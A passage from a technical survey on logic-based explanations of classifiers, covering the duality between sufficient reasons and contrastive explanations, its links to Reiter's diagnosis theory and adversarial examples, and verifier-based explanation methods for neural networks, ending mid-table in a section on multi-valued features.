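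2. A set that shares a feature with every contrastive explanation guarantees the decision. If it did not, the features outside it could flip the decision. Dropping the unnecessary ones would leave a contrastive explanation that shares no feature with the set.
3. The sets that guarantee the decision are therefore exactly the hitting sets of the contrastive explanations. Sufficient reasons are the minimal sets that guarantee the decision, so they are the minimal hitting sets.

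The other half of the theorem follows in the same way. If changing a set of features can flip the decision, the set must share a feature with every sufficient reason, since a reason with no features in the set would still guarantee the decision. Conversely, if a set shares a feature with every sufficient reason, the features outside it contain no complete reason. They therefore cannot guarantee the decision, so changing the features in the set can flip it.

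The argument does not depend on how the classifier works. With three or more classes, however, "flip" has to mean a change to any other class. The theorem of Ignatiev and colleagues does not apply to what they call targeted contrastive explanations, which show how to reach one particular class. Darwiche and Ji handle this case by explaining why the instance is not in the target class. This merges all the other classes into one, and the proof then holds for the resulting two-class problem.

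### Reiter's theory of diagnosis

Ignatiev and colleagues derived the theorem from a result about faulty equipment in Reiter's *A Theory of Diagnosis from First Principles* (1987). Reiter starts with a logical description of how a system's components normally behave and an observation that contradicts it. A conflict set is a set of components that cannot all be working, given the observation. A diagnosis is a minimal set of components whose failure would make the observation possible while all the others work. Reiter proved that the diagnoses are exactly the minimal hitting sets of the conflict sets.

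One of his examples is a circuit that adds three bits. Given the inputs 1, 0 and 1, it should output a sum bit of 0 and a carry bit of 1, but it outputs 1 and 0. The circuit has two exclusive-or gates (X1 and X2), two and-gates (A1 and A2) and an or-gate (O1). The sum bit would be correct if X1 and X2 both worked, so {X1, X2} is a conflict set. The carry bit would be correct if X1, A2 and O1 all worked, so {X1, A2, O1} is another. The minimal hitting sets give three diagnoses: X1 alone is faulty, X2 and A2 are both faulty, or X2 and O1 are both faulty.

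To apply the theorem to a classifier, one replaces the working components with the instance's feature values, and the observation with the requirement that the classifier predict a different class. Feature values that cannot all hold under this requirement guarantee the original class, so the minimal conflict sets are the sufficient reasons. The diagnoses are the contrastive explanations. SAT researchers call these minimal correction subsets, which are minimal sets of constraints whose removal allows all the others to hold together.

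Reiter also gave an algorithm that finds the diagnoses without first listing all conflict sets. It builds a tree of partial hitting sets and, at each node, calls a theorem prover to find a conflict set that contains none of the components chosen so far. On the adder, one run found all three diagnoses with five calls to the prover, only two of which returned conflict sets. Greiner, Smith and Wilkerson later showed that Reiter's version can miss diagnoses under certain conditions, an error that does not affect the theorem, and published a corrected algorithm.

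### Reading contrastive explanations off the complete reason

The contrastive explanations of a decision are the prime implicates of its complete reason, which are the minimal "or" conditions that the complete reason entails. Darwiche and Ji prove this and call them necessary reasons.

For example, the complete reason for rejecting the applicant who has only a good GPA is "not-W and (not-F or not-E)". Its prime implicates are "not-W" and "not-F or not-E", so her contrastive explanations are {W} and {F, E}. The decision table confirms this. Gaining W raises her probability to 0.9057, and gaining both F and E raises it to 0.6105. With only F it is 0.2933 and with only E it is 0.1438, both below the threshold.

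An "or" condition is false only when all its literals are false, so every feature in a contrastive explanation has to change. If the features are binary, each can change in only one way, so changing them all always flips the decision. Features with more than two values can also change in ways that leave the decision the same.

Contrastive explanations are often easier to compute than sufficient reasons. Finding a shortest sufficient reason is hard even for decision trees. Darwiche and Ji's algorithm first computes the length of the shortest contrastive explanation by working up from the bottom of the complete reason, adding lengths at each "or" and taking the smallest at each "and". In the example, "not-F or not-E" has length 2 and "not-W" has length 1, so the shortest contrastive explanation has one feature. The algorithm then discards the longer parts and lists all the shortest explanations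 in output-polynomial time.

In a decision tree, each leaf with a class other than the one predicted gives at most one contrastive explanation. *On the Explanatory Power of Decision Trees* (2021) computes all contrastive explanations of a decision in polynomial time when the features are binary. It collects the set of conditions that the instance violates on the path to each such leaf, then discards any set that contains a smaller one.

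A decision can have many more sufficient reasons than contrastive explanations. For example, suppose a classifier has 20 pairs of binary features and admits any applicant with at least one feature from each pair. An applicant with all 40 features has 20 contrastive explanations, one for each pair. Each of her sufficient reasons contains one feature from every pair, so there are 2^20 of them, more than a million. The contrastive explanations are therefore more useful for understanding this decision.

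A solver can find a contrastive explanation by reversing the deletion algorithm. It starts with all features free, requires a different class, and restores the original values one at a time, keeping each one only if a different class is still possible. For the applicant with all four features, it can restore W and then F, because the classifier still rejects her if she lacks E and G. Restoring either E or G would then guarantee admission, so the result is {E, G}. Better algorithms need a number of solver calls that grows only logarithmically with the number of features. Every algorithm for finding a sufficient reason known to Ignatiev and colleagues in 2020 needed at least a linear number of calls in the worst case.

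### A duality for whole classes

The 2020 theorem is about a single decision. *On Relating Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, published a year earlier by Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva, proves a similar theorem about a whole class. In that paper, an explanation is a minimal set of feature values that guarantees the class, whether or not a particular instance has them. WG, WFE and FEG are explanations of "admit" in this sense. A counterexample is a minimal set of feature values that guarantees a different class, whereas in the solver queries above it was a single instance. The absence of both W and F is one counterexample to "admit".

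Two sets of feature values conflict if they give different values to the same feature. The theorem is that every explanation of a class conflicts with every counterexample to it. If an explanation and a counterexample did not conflict, some instance would have all the values in both. That instance would belong to the class because of the explanation and to another class because of the counterexample, but a classifier assigns only one class to each instance.

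Ignatiev and colleagues illustrate the theorem with a textbook problem by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, in which a customer decides whether to wait for a table at a restaurant. A learned set of rules uses four tests: whether the restaurant has some customers (as opposed to being empty or full), whether it is the weekend, whether the restaurant is in the top price category and whether the estimated wait exceeds 60 minutes. The prediction "wait" has two explanations:

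- some customers, and a wait of at most 60 minutes;
- a weekend, a lower price, and a wait of at most 60 minutes.

It also has three counterexamples. The table shows the test on which each of them conflicts with each explanation.

| Counterexample | Conflict with "some customers" explanation | Conflict with "weekend" explanation |
|---|---|---|
| not a weekend, and empty or full | customers | weekend |
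| wait over 60 minutes | wait | wait |
| empty or full, and top price | customers | price |

The explanations are the minimal sets of values that conflict with every counterexample, so they can be computed from the counterexamples. Suppose a set conflicts with every counterexample, but some instance with those values is in a different class. Removing unnecessary values from that instance would leave a counterexample that does not conflict with the set, which is a contradiction. With two classes, the same argument shows that the counterexamples can be computed from the explanations.

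Counterexamples to a class also give the contrastive explanations of each decision, which are the minimal sets of features on which the instance differs from a counterexample. Each counterexample to "admit" is the absence of a pair of features: W and F, W and E, W and G, F and G, or E and G. The applicant with only W and G already lacks F and E, so she differs from these counterexamples on {W}, {W}, {W, G}, {G} and {G}, respectively. The minimal sets are {W} and {G}, as before.

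### Alternating between candidates and solver checks

The 2019 algorithm builds the lists of explanations and counterexamples together, so the search for explanations can begin before either list is complete. It repeatedly proposes a smallest set of values that conflicts with every counterexample found so far, and a solver checks whether this candidate guarantees the class. If it does, the candidate is a new explanation, and the algorithm skips any later set that contains it. If not, the solver returns an instance in another class. The algorithm removes values from this instance one at a time, as long as the rest still guarantee the other class, and adds what remains to the list of counterexamples.

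A possible run on the restaurant rules looks like this:

| Candidate | Guarantees "wait"? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| no values | no | counterexample: not a weekend, and empty or full |
| some customers | no | counterexample: wait over 60 minutes |
| some customers, wait at most 60 minutes | yes | first explanation |
| weekend, wait at most 60 minutes | no | counterexample: empty or full, and top price |
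| weekend, lower price, wait at most 60 minutes | yes | second explanation |

Every other set that conflicts with all three counterexamples contains one of the two explanations, so the algorithm stops. It has checked five of the 81 possible candidates, since a candidate can set each of the four tests to yes, set it to no, or leave it out. Because the algorithm always tries a smallest remaining candidate, no explanation is smaller than the first one it finds.

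Checking a candidate and finding a smallest set that conflicts with all known counterexamples are both NP-hard in general. Ignatiev and colleagues warn that the algorithm may also have to list every explanation and every counterexample, and there can be exponentially many of each.

This can happen in a variant of the classifier that has 20 pairs of features and admits anyone who has both features of at least one pair. There are 20 explanations, each with two features, and the algorithm finds them all within its first 821 candidates, the number of sets with at most two of the 40 features. But a counterexample has to remove one feature from every pair, so there are 2^20 = 1,048,576 counterexamples. Each candidate with exactly one feature from each pair conflicts with every counterexample except the one that removes all the other features, so the algorithm has to find all the counterexamples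 before it can establish that there are no more explanations. A user who wants only a few explanations can stop much earlier.

### The 2019 demonstration on handwritten digits

Ignatiev and colleagues demonstrated the class theorem on neural networks that distinguish two handwritten digits, such as 5 and 6. They made every pixel black or white. A whole image has too many explanations and counterexamples to list, so they allowed only the pixels in a small patch to change. They chose patches they expected to be crucial for telling the digits apart.

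For an image of a 5, the patch had 20 pixels. The algorithm found 20 explanations, each a single black pixel, and one counterexample in which all 20 pixels are white. For an image of a 6, the patch had seven pixels. The algorithm found seven explanations, each a single white pixel, and one counterexample in which all seven pixels are black. In both cases, each explanation conflicts with the counterexample on its only pixel, as the theorem requires. Applying the counterexample to the original image changes the network's answer from 5 to 6 for the first image and from 6 to 5 for the second.

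A one-pixel explanation holds only if 764 pixels of the first image, or 777 of the second, keep their original values. The explanations of the 5 cover the 2^20 images that differ from the original only inside the patch, out of about 10^236 possible black-and-white images of that size, so they do not show that one black pixel makes the network answer "5" for other images. An explanation that held for all images would also need pixels from outside the patch. The 2018 explanations of similar networks, which let every pixel change, were far larger.

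The duality still holds when most of a network's inputs are fixed, because the network is still a function of the remaining ones. However, the resulting explanations concern only variations of one image, while the theorem covers a whole class. The demonstration therefore illustrates the duality correctly on two very small functions, but gives little indication of how the algorithm would perform on complete images.

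### Uses of the duality since 2019

The 2020 paper adapts the alternating algorithm to single decisions, where a candidate only needs to share a feature with each known contrastive explanation. Ignatiev and colleagues used it to list every sufficient reason for every decision on six data sets. The classifiers were boosted trees with 50 trees of depth three per class. The table gives averages per decision.

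| Data set | Sufficient reasons | Features in each | Contrastive explanations | Features in each | Time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | 9.4 | 5.3 | 11.9 | 2.4 | 1.4 |
| Lending | 1.8 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 1.4 | 0.1 |
| Recidivism | 16.4 | 6.4 | 21.1 | 2.6 | 1.0 |
| Compas (reoffending) | 2.5 | 3.8 | 4.6 | 1.5 | 0.1 |
| German (credit) | 59.2 | 7.5 | 66.8 | 3.6 | 16.9 |
| Spambase | 8.1 | 4.6 | 10.6 | 2.3 | 2.9 |

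The two lists had similar lengths, unlike those of the 20-pair classifiers. Contrastive explanations were shorter on every data set, and many had only one feature, so they may be easier for people to use. Listing every explanation was practical for these models, but the hardest decision in the German data took 193 seconds, and the most solver calls for any decision was 7,829. The spam classifier used only ten words per email because the full data set was too large for the method.

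Contrastive explanations can also be useful when there are too many to list. In another experiment, the researchers trained boosted trees to distinguish real handwritten digits from images produced by a generative neural network. For a real image of a 6, many of the one-pixel contrastive explanations were at the edge of the image. Generated digits often had a few grey pixels there, but real ones rarely did, and the classifier had learned to rely on this flaw. SHAP, a widely used method that assigns each feature an importance score, also marked edge pixels as important, but it did not show that changing only one of them could flip the decision.

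Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2023), in *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems*, use the duality to find smallest explanations. They collect contrastive explanations and compute a smallest hitting set, which is often faster than searching for a smallest sufficient reason directly. They also extend the definitions to networks that choose a series of actions, such as those that steer a robot. In one small example, a network chooses the same action twice, and the third of its three inputs is enough to guarantee the action each time. That input cannot change between the two steps, so fixing it once explains both actions, whereas explaining each step separately would list it twice.

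A contrastive explanation identifies features to change, but not which other features must stay the same for the new decision to hold. Ignatiev and colleagues (2026) therefore combine it with a sufficient reason for the new decision, and call the result a conjunctive counterfactual explanation. For the applicant with only a good GPA, the contrastive explanation {W} leads to an admission whose sufficient reason is WG. Gaining W while keeping G therefore guarantees admission, whatever happens to F and E. Existing programs can compute this combined explanation, since it takes one contrastive explanation of the original decision and one sufficient reason for the changed instance.

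The same duality holds in settings further from ordinary classification, as long as fixing more information never removes a guarantee. *SAT-Based Rigorous Explanations for Decision Lists* (2021) applies it to ordered lists of if-then rules, and *On Logic-Based Explainability with Partially Specified Inputs* (2023) proves it for instances with missing feature values. *A Formal Framework for the Explanation of Finite Automata Decisions* (2026) extends it to finite automata, which read a string of symbols and accept or reject it. Explanations there concern positions in the string instead of features. *Formal Explanations for Linear Temporal Logic over Finite Traces* (2026) relies on the duality for a logic that describes how events unfold over time. *Efficient Explanations With Relevant Sets* (2021) proves a first version for probabilistic explanations, which only have to make the predicted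 class sufficiently likely. Their counterparts are sets of features that, if changed, are sufficiently likely to change the class.

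## From counterexamples to adversarial examples

One counterexample to "admit" is the absence of W and G. It fits an applicant who still has F and E, but it also fits one with no positive features, who may have little in common with the admitted applicant. Rejecting either applicant may also be correct. An adversarial example, by contrast, is usually misclassified and must be close to a given instance, so connecting counterexamples to adversarial examples requires a measure of distance.

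Research on adversarial examples uses several distance measures. The Hamming distance counts the features that change. The Manhattan distance adds up the sizes of the changes, and the Euclidean distance is the straight-line distance. The Chebyshev distance is the largest change to any single feature, so it stays small even if every pixel of an image changes slightly.

### The nearest counterexample

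In their 2019 paper, Ignatiev and colleagues define an adversarial example as the instance of a different class that is closest to the original. To construct one, they take the counterexample closest to the original and set any features it doesn't specify to their original values.

As shown earlier, the applicant with only W and G is at Hamming distance 1 from four of the five counterexamples to "admit" and at distance 2 from the fifth. Filling in the features that the four closest leave open gives two adversarial examples, an applicant with only G and one with only W. The applicant with all four features is at distance 2 from every counterexample, so there are five adversarial examples, each missing two features.

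Nothing closer can exist, because any instance in a different class can be reduced to a counterexample by dropping feature values. Resetting the dropped features to their original values keeps the instance out of the original class, which the counterexample alone rules out. It also can't increase the distance, since the reset features now match the original instance. The construction therefore always reaches the smallest possible distance. Ignatiev and colleagues assume that each feature's values are ordered, which most distances require but the Hamming distance does not.

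The theorem is more useful for linking counterexamples to adversarial examples than for finding adversarial examples. Using it to find them requires the full list of counterexamples, and the classifier that admits anyone with both features of at least one of 20 pairs has more than a million counterexamples. Yet an applicant who has only the two features of one pair is one change from rejection, and trying all 40 single changes would find it. In practice, programs search directly for a close instance that the network classifies differently. Most follow the gradient of the network's output, which is fast but can miss an adversarial example that exists. Solver-based programs are slower but can prove that none exists.

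### Fewest changes and other distances

*The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness* (Izza and Marques-Silva, 2023) states a proposition that connects Hamming distance to contrastive explanations. If changing a set of k features can flip the decision, there is an adversarial example within Hamming distance k. Conversely, the features that an adversarial example changes form a set that can flip the decision. The size of the smallest contrastive explanation is therefore the minimum number of feature changes needed to flip the decision. This number is 2 for the applicant with all four features and 1 for the applicant with only W and G.

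The result does not carry over to other distances, because a contrastive explanation lists which features change but not by how much. An example from Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *From Robustness to Explainability and Back Again*, makes this easy to see. Their classifier has three real-valued features, here called a, b and c, and assigns class 1 when

0 < a < 2 and 4a ≥ b + c.

The instance a = b = c = 1 is in class 1. Each feature can flip the decision alone, so there are three contrastive explanations with one feature each. To flip it alone, a has to fall by slightly more than 0.5, while b or c would have to rise by more than 2. If a falls while b and c rise, changing each by slightly more than 1/3 is enough. Under the Chebyshev distance, the closest adversarial examples therefore change all three features, although the smallest contrastive explanation contains only one. Attacks on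 image classifiers often work similarly, making many changes that are each too small to notice.

### Counterfactual explanations and the true label

Outside logic-based research, a common way to explain a decision is a counterfactual explanation, which presents a similar case with a different outcome, such as "with a salary 5,000 euros higher and one loan fewer, you would have received the loan". Programs usually find such a case by minimizing the sum of its distance from the original and a penalty for missing the desired class. The same optimization produces adversarial examples. Sandra Wachter and her co-authors, who proposed counterfactual explanations for machine learning in 2017, called an adversarial example "a counterfactual by a different name".

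Freiesleben (2020) disagrees in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*. The main argument is that an adversarial example must be misclassified relative to its true label, whereas a counterfactual may be classified correctly or incorrectly. An image classifier that correctly classified every image that has a true label would still have counterfactuals. For an image of a 3, one counterfactual would be the closest image that it classifies as a 9, and that image would really show a 9. But the classifier would have no adversarial examples, because it would misclassify no images.

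Freiesleben treats proximity as a second, lesser difference between counterfactuals and adversarial examples. A counterfactual has to be as close as possible to the original input. Suppose a higher salary alone would have secured an applicant's loan, but the bank shows her a case with both a higher salary and a different gender. She would wrongly conclude that her gender had affected the decision. An attacker doesn't need the closest example, because one further beyond the decision boundary still fools the classifier and is often more likely to fool other models too.

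The same optimization yields explanations for loans and attacks for images. Freiesleben argues that this is because training images cover a tiny part of an enormous input space, and images of different classes lie far apart. The nearest point in another class is therefore likely to be in a region where the classifier had no training data and is unreliable. Loan data, by contrast, have fewer features with simpler relationships, and counterfactual methods often add constraints that keep the result realistic.

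Kieran Browne and Ben Swift argue instead that counterfactuals and adversarial examples are mathematically the same and differ only in whether the features mean anything to people. They say pixels don't mean anything to people, so a counterfactual for an image can only serve as an attack. Freiesleben replies that researchers have produced meaningful counterfactuals for images and adversarial examples for tabular data, so the type of data can't be the difference between them.

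Under Freiesleben's definitions, the 2019 construction produces counterfactuals, which are adversarial examples only if they are misclassified and close enough to the original instance. A solver cannot check for misclassification, because the true label is not part of the model. Verification research avoids this problem by choosing a distance so small that the true label should not change. That is reasonable for barely visible changes to an image, but not for the admissions classifier, where the smallest possible change is the loss of a whole qualification. If an applicant no longer has a good GPA, rejecting them may be correct. Most of the work described below drops the misclassification condition and uses "adversarial example" for any instance within the chosen distance that receives a different class.

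### The robustness of compiled networks

The smallest number of feature changes that flips a decision measures its robustness, and one pass through a decision diagram computes it. An end node gets 0 if its class differs from the original decision and infinity if it matches. A test node gets the smaller of two numbers: the number at the child the instance goes to, and one plus the number at the other child. For the applicant with all four features, the G node gets 1 because losing G leads to rejection. E1 and F1 each get 2, E2 and F2 each get 1, and the top node gets 2.

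Shi, Shih and colleagues (2020) extend this from single decisions to whole networks in *On Tractable Representations of Binary Neural Networks*. They compile binary neural networks into decision diagrams or a more general type of circuit called a sentential decision diagram. From the compiled form they compute a network's expected robustness, which is the fewest input changes that would flip its decision, averaged over all possible inputs.

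For the admissions classifier, applicants are on average 1.25 changes away from the other decision. Twelve of the sixteen applicants are one change away. The four applicants with all the features, none of them, only F, or only E are two changes away.

In a case study on handwritten digits, Shi and colleagues compared two networks trained on the same data. Both were highly accurate, but one was much more robust than the other. Accuracy depends only on the decisions for a set of test images, not on how far those images are from the decision boundary, so a developer who chose between the networks by accuracy would miss the difference.

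Average robustness gives every possible input the same weight. Almost all possible black-and-white images look like random noise, so real digits contribute almost nothing to the average. A network could therefore have a high average and still be easy to fool on real digits. The same diagram also gives the robustness of particular images, which is a better guide to how easily the network can be fooled on those digits.

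### Explanations within a distance

Sufficient reasons that hold for all inputs are hard to compute for large networks, so Huang and Marques-Silva add a distance limit, ε, to the definitions. A distance-restricted sufficient reason is a minimal set S of features such that, for every instance x,

if x agrees with the original on S and is within distance ε of it, then x has the same class.

A distance-restricted contrastive explanation is a minimal set of features whose values can be changed to flip the decision while staying within distance ε of the original input. The ordinary definitions are a special case where the distance is Hamming distance and ε is the total number of features.

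The next table gives all the explanations for the instance a = b = c = 1, calculated with the Chebyshev distance, so each feature can change by at most ε.

| Limit ε | Contrastive explanations | Sufficient reasons |
|---|---|---|
| up to 1/3 | none | the empty set |
| above 1/3, up to 0.4 | {a, b, c} | {a}, {b}, {c} |
| above 0.4, up to 0.5 | {a, b}, {a, c} | {a}, {b, c} |
| above 0.5, up to 1 | {a} | {a} |
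| above 1, up to 2 | {a}, {b, c} | {a, b}, {a, c} |
| above 2 | {a}, {b}, {c} | {a, b, c} |

In every row, the sufficient reasons are the minimal hitting sets of the contrastive explanations, and vice versa. Huang and Marques-Silva prove that this duality holds for any distance and any limit. The earlier proof still works because, even with a distance limit, freeing more features never makes the decision harder to flip.

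The table also shows how much the explanation depends on ε. Fixing b is enough at a limit of 0.4 but not at 0.45. A set that is sufficient at one limit is sufficient at every smaller limit, though it may contain unnecessary features there. Huang and Marques-Silva state that the number of sufficient reasons never falls as the limit grows, but in this example it falls from three to two and then to one. They need only a weaker result, which does hold. If changing a set of features can flip the decision within one limit, it can also do so within any larger limit.

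In the special case in the first row, there is no adversarial example within ε, so every instance within that distance has the same class. No feature has to stay fixed to guarantee the decision, so the only sufficient reason is the empty set. Izza and Marques-Silva (2024), in *Efficient Contrastive Explanations on Demand*, point out that the duality still holds, because there are no contrastive explanations that a sufficient reason would have to hit.

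An empty explanation is correct but uninformative. If a network robustly classifies an image as a 7, the distance-restricted explanation identifies none of the pixels that make it a 7. The explanation identifies the features that must stay fixed to rule out adversarial examples, rather than what the network recognized. Getting a non-empty explanation requires raising ε until an adversarial example appears. Researchers usually leave robust images out of their averages, as Boumazouza and colleagues did.

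### Using a robustness verifier

A robustness verifier is a program that takes a network, an input and a limit ε, and either finds an adversarial example or proves that none exists. Huang and Marques-Silva realized that such a program can answer the deletion algorithm's queries. It only has to let the user fix some features, report only genuine adversarial examples, and always find one if one exists.

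With a limit of 0.45 in the example above, the algorithm can free a, because a alone would have to change by more than 0.5 to alter the decision. If either b or c is then freed as well, the verifier finds an adversarial example, so both stay fixed and the result is {b, c}. If the algorithm instead starts with b and c, it can free both, and the result is {a}.

If the verifier times out on a query, the algorithm keeps the feature, so the final set is still sufficient but may not be minimal.

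Huang and Marques-Silva tested the method with Marabou, an SMT-based verifier, on 45 networks from ACAS Xu, an aircraft collision avoidance system. Each network has five inputs, five classes and 300 ReLU neurons in six hidden layers. Earlier exact methods could only explain networks with a few tens of ReLU neurons. They chose three random points per network and computed one sufficient reason for each point at limits of 0.05 and 0.1, allowing up to 4,800 seconds per query. The larger limit took longer because the verifier had to cover more inputs.

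The networks could be larger partly because the problem was easier than in earlier work, where explanations had to hold for all inputs. The networks also have only five features, so each explanation took five queries, compared with 784 for an image of a handwritten digit. Later work has mostly tried to reduce the number of queries or the computation each one needs.

### Explaining image classifiers

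Min Wu, Haoze Wu and Clark Barrett introduced VeriX in 2022 to explain image classifiers with a verifier. It ranks the pixels by how strongly they affect the network's output and tries to free the least influential first, which tends to leave a small set of influential pixels. Its successor, VeriX+, adds the group tests described earlier and a version of QuickXplain, an older algorithm that repeatedly splits the features in half. The QuickXplain version can find smaller explanations but takes longer.

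Boumazouza and colleagues object that a good ranking requires knowing which pixels matter, which is what the explanation is supposed to reveal. Their program, FAME, does not follow a fixed order. Its linear limits become less precise as more pixels vary, so it first calculates them assuming that only a certain number of the undecided pixels can change together. It then frees a group of pixels no larger than that number and recalculates the limits.

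Choosing the largest group that fits within the limits is NP-hard when there are more than two classes, so FAME uses a greedy rule. In a single round, this rule was about 9 to 12 times faster than an exact solver, and the average explanation was at most about nine pixels larger. For a convolutional network trained on handwritten digits, repeating the rounds reduced the average explanation from 190 to 122 pixels and increased the time from 0.5 to 5.6 seconds. But for a fully connected network trained on traffic signs, the reported average rose from 243 to 333 pixels. All these explanations allowed only small changes, with an ε of 0.05 for the digits and 0.01 for the traffic signs.

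Izza and Marques-Silva used a verifier to find contrastive explanations. They start from a binary search. With the features in some order, the algorithm looks for the shortest initial group that can flip the decision when all its members are free to change. The last feature in that group must be part of the explanation, and all later features can stay fixed. The search then repeats on the earlier features. In the example with a limit of 0.45, a alone can't flip the decision but a and b together can, so b is part of the explanation and c is not. A second search adds a, giving {a, b}.

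The number of queries is roughly the size of the explanation multiplied by the logarithm of the number of features. The researchers' program, SwiftCXp, also runs many queries in parallel. The table compares SwiftCXp, using 30 processors, with the plain binary search. Each run had a four-hour limit.

| Network | ε | Pixels in explanation | SwiftCXp (s) | Binary search (s) | Binary searches unfinished |
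|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, small fully connected | 0.08 | 66 | 91 | 75 | 35% |
| Digits, fully connected | 0.08 | 186 | 588 | 611 | 20% |
| Digits, convolutional | 0.15 | 572 | 933 | none finished | 100% |
| Traffic signs, small convolutional | 0.008 | 130 | 18 | none finished | 100% |
| Traffic signs, fully connected | 0.15 | 216 | 68 | none finished | 100% |

On the first two networks, the average times are similar, but the figures for binary search cover only the runs that finished. SwiftCXp's main advantage is that it finished every time.

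These explanations are much larger than the contrastive explanations of boosted trees described earlier, many of which contained a single pixel. A pixel in those explanations could take any value, but here each pixel can change only slightly, so many have to change together. For the convolutional digit network, the average explanation contains 572 of the image's 784 pixels. Such a list shows that small changes spread over most of the image can fool the network, but a person could learn little else from it.

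### Robustness against one particular class

Misreading a stop sign as "no passing" is less serious than misreading it as a speed limit of 60, but VeriX treats both as adversarial examples. *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods* (Wang, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues, 2026) argues that limited computing time should go to the errors that matter most, and asks the user to name the dangerous class.

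The program ViTaX ranks the pixels by how strongly they affect the network's tendency to confuse the true class with the target class. It then searches for the largest group at the top of the ranking that can change by up to ε, in any direction, without the target class overtaking the true one. Binary search works here because adding pixels can only make this guarantee harder to keep. In a small example with 16 features, the largest such group is the top five.

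The result has the form "even if these pixels change slightly, the network will not prefer 60 to stop". The listed pixels can change while the rest stay fixed, so the result is closer to the reverse of a sufficient reason, though it is easy to misread as one. The fixed pixels are sufficient to rule out the target class as long as the changes stay within the limit, but they may not be a minimal set.

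The guarantee also applies only to the target class, so the same changes might still make the network classify the stop sign as "no passing". ViTaX checks the guarantee conservatively, by requiring the lowest possible score of the true class to exceed the highest possible score of the target class. These extremes may occur at different inputs, so a failed check does not prove that the network can confuse the two classes.

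Wang and colleagues tested ViTaX on images of digits, letters and traffic signs, and on a regression task. They report over 30% higher fidelity than existing methods, meaning the explanations reflected the networks' behaviour more closely.

### Neural additive models

Another way to reduce the cost is to choose a network that is easier to explain. A neural additive model passes each feature through its own small neural network and adds up the outputs:

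score = constant + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + ... + fₙ(xₙ).

For two classes, the decision depends on whether the score is at least zero. Naive Bayes has the same form in log-odds, with a table of weights in place of each small network.

*Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2026) adapts the naive Bayes method, which frees the features with the smallest swings first. A feature's swing is now the furthest its output can fall when the feature changes by at most ε. The exact value would be hard to find, so a verifier narrows each feature's swing to an interval until the intervals no longer overlap, which is enough to order the features. Each query takes little compute because it involves only one small network, and the queries can run in parallel.

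A second binary search then finds how many features can be free at once, starting with those that have the smallest swing. With 30 features, this takes about five queries to the whole model. The features that remain fixed form a smallest sufficient reason within the distance limit.

The table compares the method with the usual deletion algorithm, which tests the features in order of sensitivity and guarantees only a minimal reason.

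| Data set | Size, smallest reason | Time (s) | Size, deletion algorithm | Time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 4.0 | 36 | 16.3 | 637 |
| Credit | 3.8 | 133 | 3.8 | 408 |
| Home equity loans (FICO HELOC) | 5.6 | 318 | 9.5 | 250 |

The new method was faster on two data sets and slower on the third. Its reasons were shorter by varying amounts, and on the credit data, deletion in a good order gave reasons that were almost as short.

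People usually interpret these models by plotting each small network's output at sampled points. Bassan and colleagues tested whether sampling is enough by replacing every verifier query with 1,000 evenly spaced samples. The computation then took only 5 to 7 seconds, but just 31% of the resulting explanations on the credit data and 25% on the home equity data were sufficient. The samples can miss narrow dips in a feature's output, so an explanation can omit a feature that could flip the decision.

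The method relies entirely on the additive structure, in which one feature's effect on the score can't depend on another feature's value. This is a severe restriction for images, where a single pixel means little without its neighbours.

### Local robustness as a certificate

A classifier is locally robust at an instance if no adversarial example lies within ε of it. Developers and researchers often check this property at many test points and present the results as evidence that a classifier is safe. Izza and Marques-Silva (2023) argue that this practice is misguided.

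Their main argument is that a classifier with real-valued features that uses at least two classes cannot be robust at every point, whatever the value of ε. A straight line from an instance in one class to an instance in another must cross a decision boundary, and at the crossing point an arbitrarily small step changes the class. The same holds for discrete features once ε allows the smallest possible change.

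They illustrate this with a one-feature classifier that predicts class 1 from about 0.6946 upwards. The training points are 0, 0.3, 0.4, 0.7 and 1. Someone who tests only these points will find the classifier robust for any ε below 0.0054, the distance from 0.7 to the boundary, but at 0.6946 it is not robust for any ε.

They also searched for such points in 13 binarized neural networks that classify handwritten digits or small colour photographs. A solver received two copies of each network and looked for two inputs that differed in one pixel but that the network classified differently. It found a pair for every network, taking between 0.2 and 158 seconds. The inputs did not have to resemble digits or photographs, so the experiment confirms that boundaries exist but does not show that they pass close to realistic images.

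Izza and Marques-Silva discuss the most natural reply, which is based on this point. Many researchers who certify robustness sample inputs from the distribution they expect in use and estimate how often the classifier is robust, without claiming that it is robust everywhere. Izza and Marques-Silva answer that such a guarantee is only probabilistic. It depends on a distribution inferred from a tiny part of the feature space, and an unlikely input can still occur. They add that solver-based verifiers have no clear way to take a distribution into account, and treat all inputs within ε as possible.

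Other researchers have tried to avoid the problem by changing the classifier or narrowing their claims about it. Klas Leino, Zifan Wang and Matt Fredrikson train networks that can decline to classify an input close to a boundary. Others claim robustness only for a finite set of points or for particular regions. Izza and Marques-Silva accept that these narrower guarantees can be valid but consider them too limited, since no one knows in advance which inputs a classifier will receive.

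Their argument is decisive against anyone who concludes from a sample of points that a classifier is robust everywhere, but it is less convincing as a case against local robustness itself. They write that any classifier declared locally robust is guaranteed not to be, which treats a statement about one point as if it were about all points. A proof that no adversarial example exists within ε of a particular image remains correct even if the classifier fails elsewhere. Any useful classifier has boundaries, because without them it would give every input the same class. They matter in practice when they pass close to the inputs that people actually submit. A fast enough verifier can check each new input as it arrives, without generalizing from a sample.

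Izza and Marques-Silva still consider verifiers useful for computing explanations. A distance-restricted explanation applies to a single instance and does not show whether the classifier is robust elsewhere.

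## Features with more than two values

Most of the examples so far use binary features, which can change in only one way. Blood type has four values, and age has many more. The definitions of sufficient reasons and contrastive explanations apply to such features unchanged, and two of their main properties still hold. A sufficient reason guarantees the decision whatever values the other features have. Sufficient reasons and contrastive explanations are still each other's minimal hitting sets, because the proof depends only on which features are fixed and which are free.

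However, both kinds of explanation become less informative. A sufficient reason can include only the values that the instance has, so it can contain "blood type is A" but not "blood type is A or B", even if both blood types lead to the same decision. A contrastive explanation shows only that some change to its features flips the decision, and other changes to the same features may not.

### A decision based on age and BMI

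Darwiche uses the decision tree mentioned earlier to illustrate the problem. The tree tests age against 18 and 40 and body mass index (BMI) against 25, 27 and 30, then answers "yes" or "no".

| Age | BMI under 25 | 25 up to 27 | 27 up to 30 | 30 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| under 18 | no | no | no | yes |
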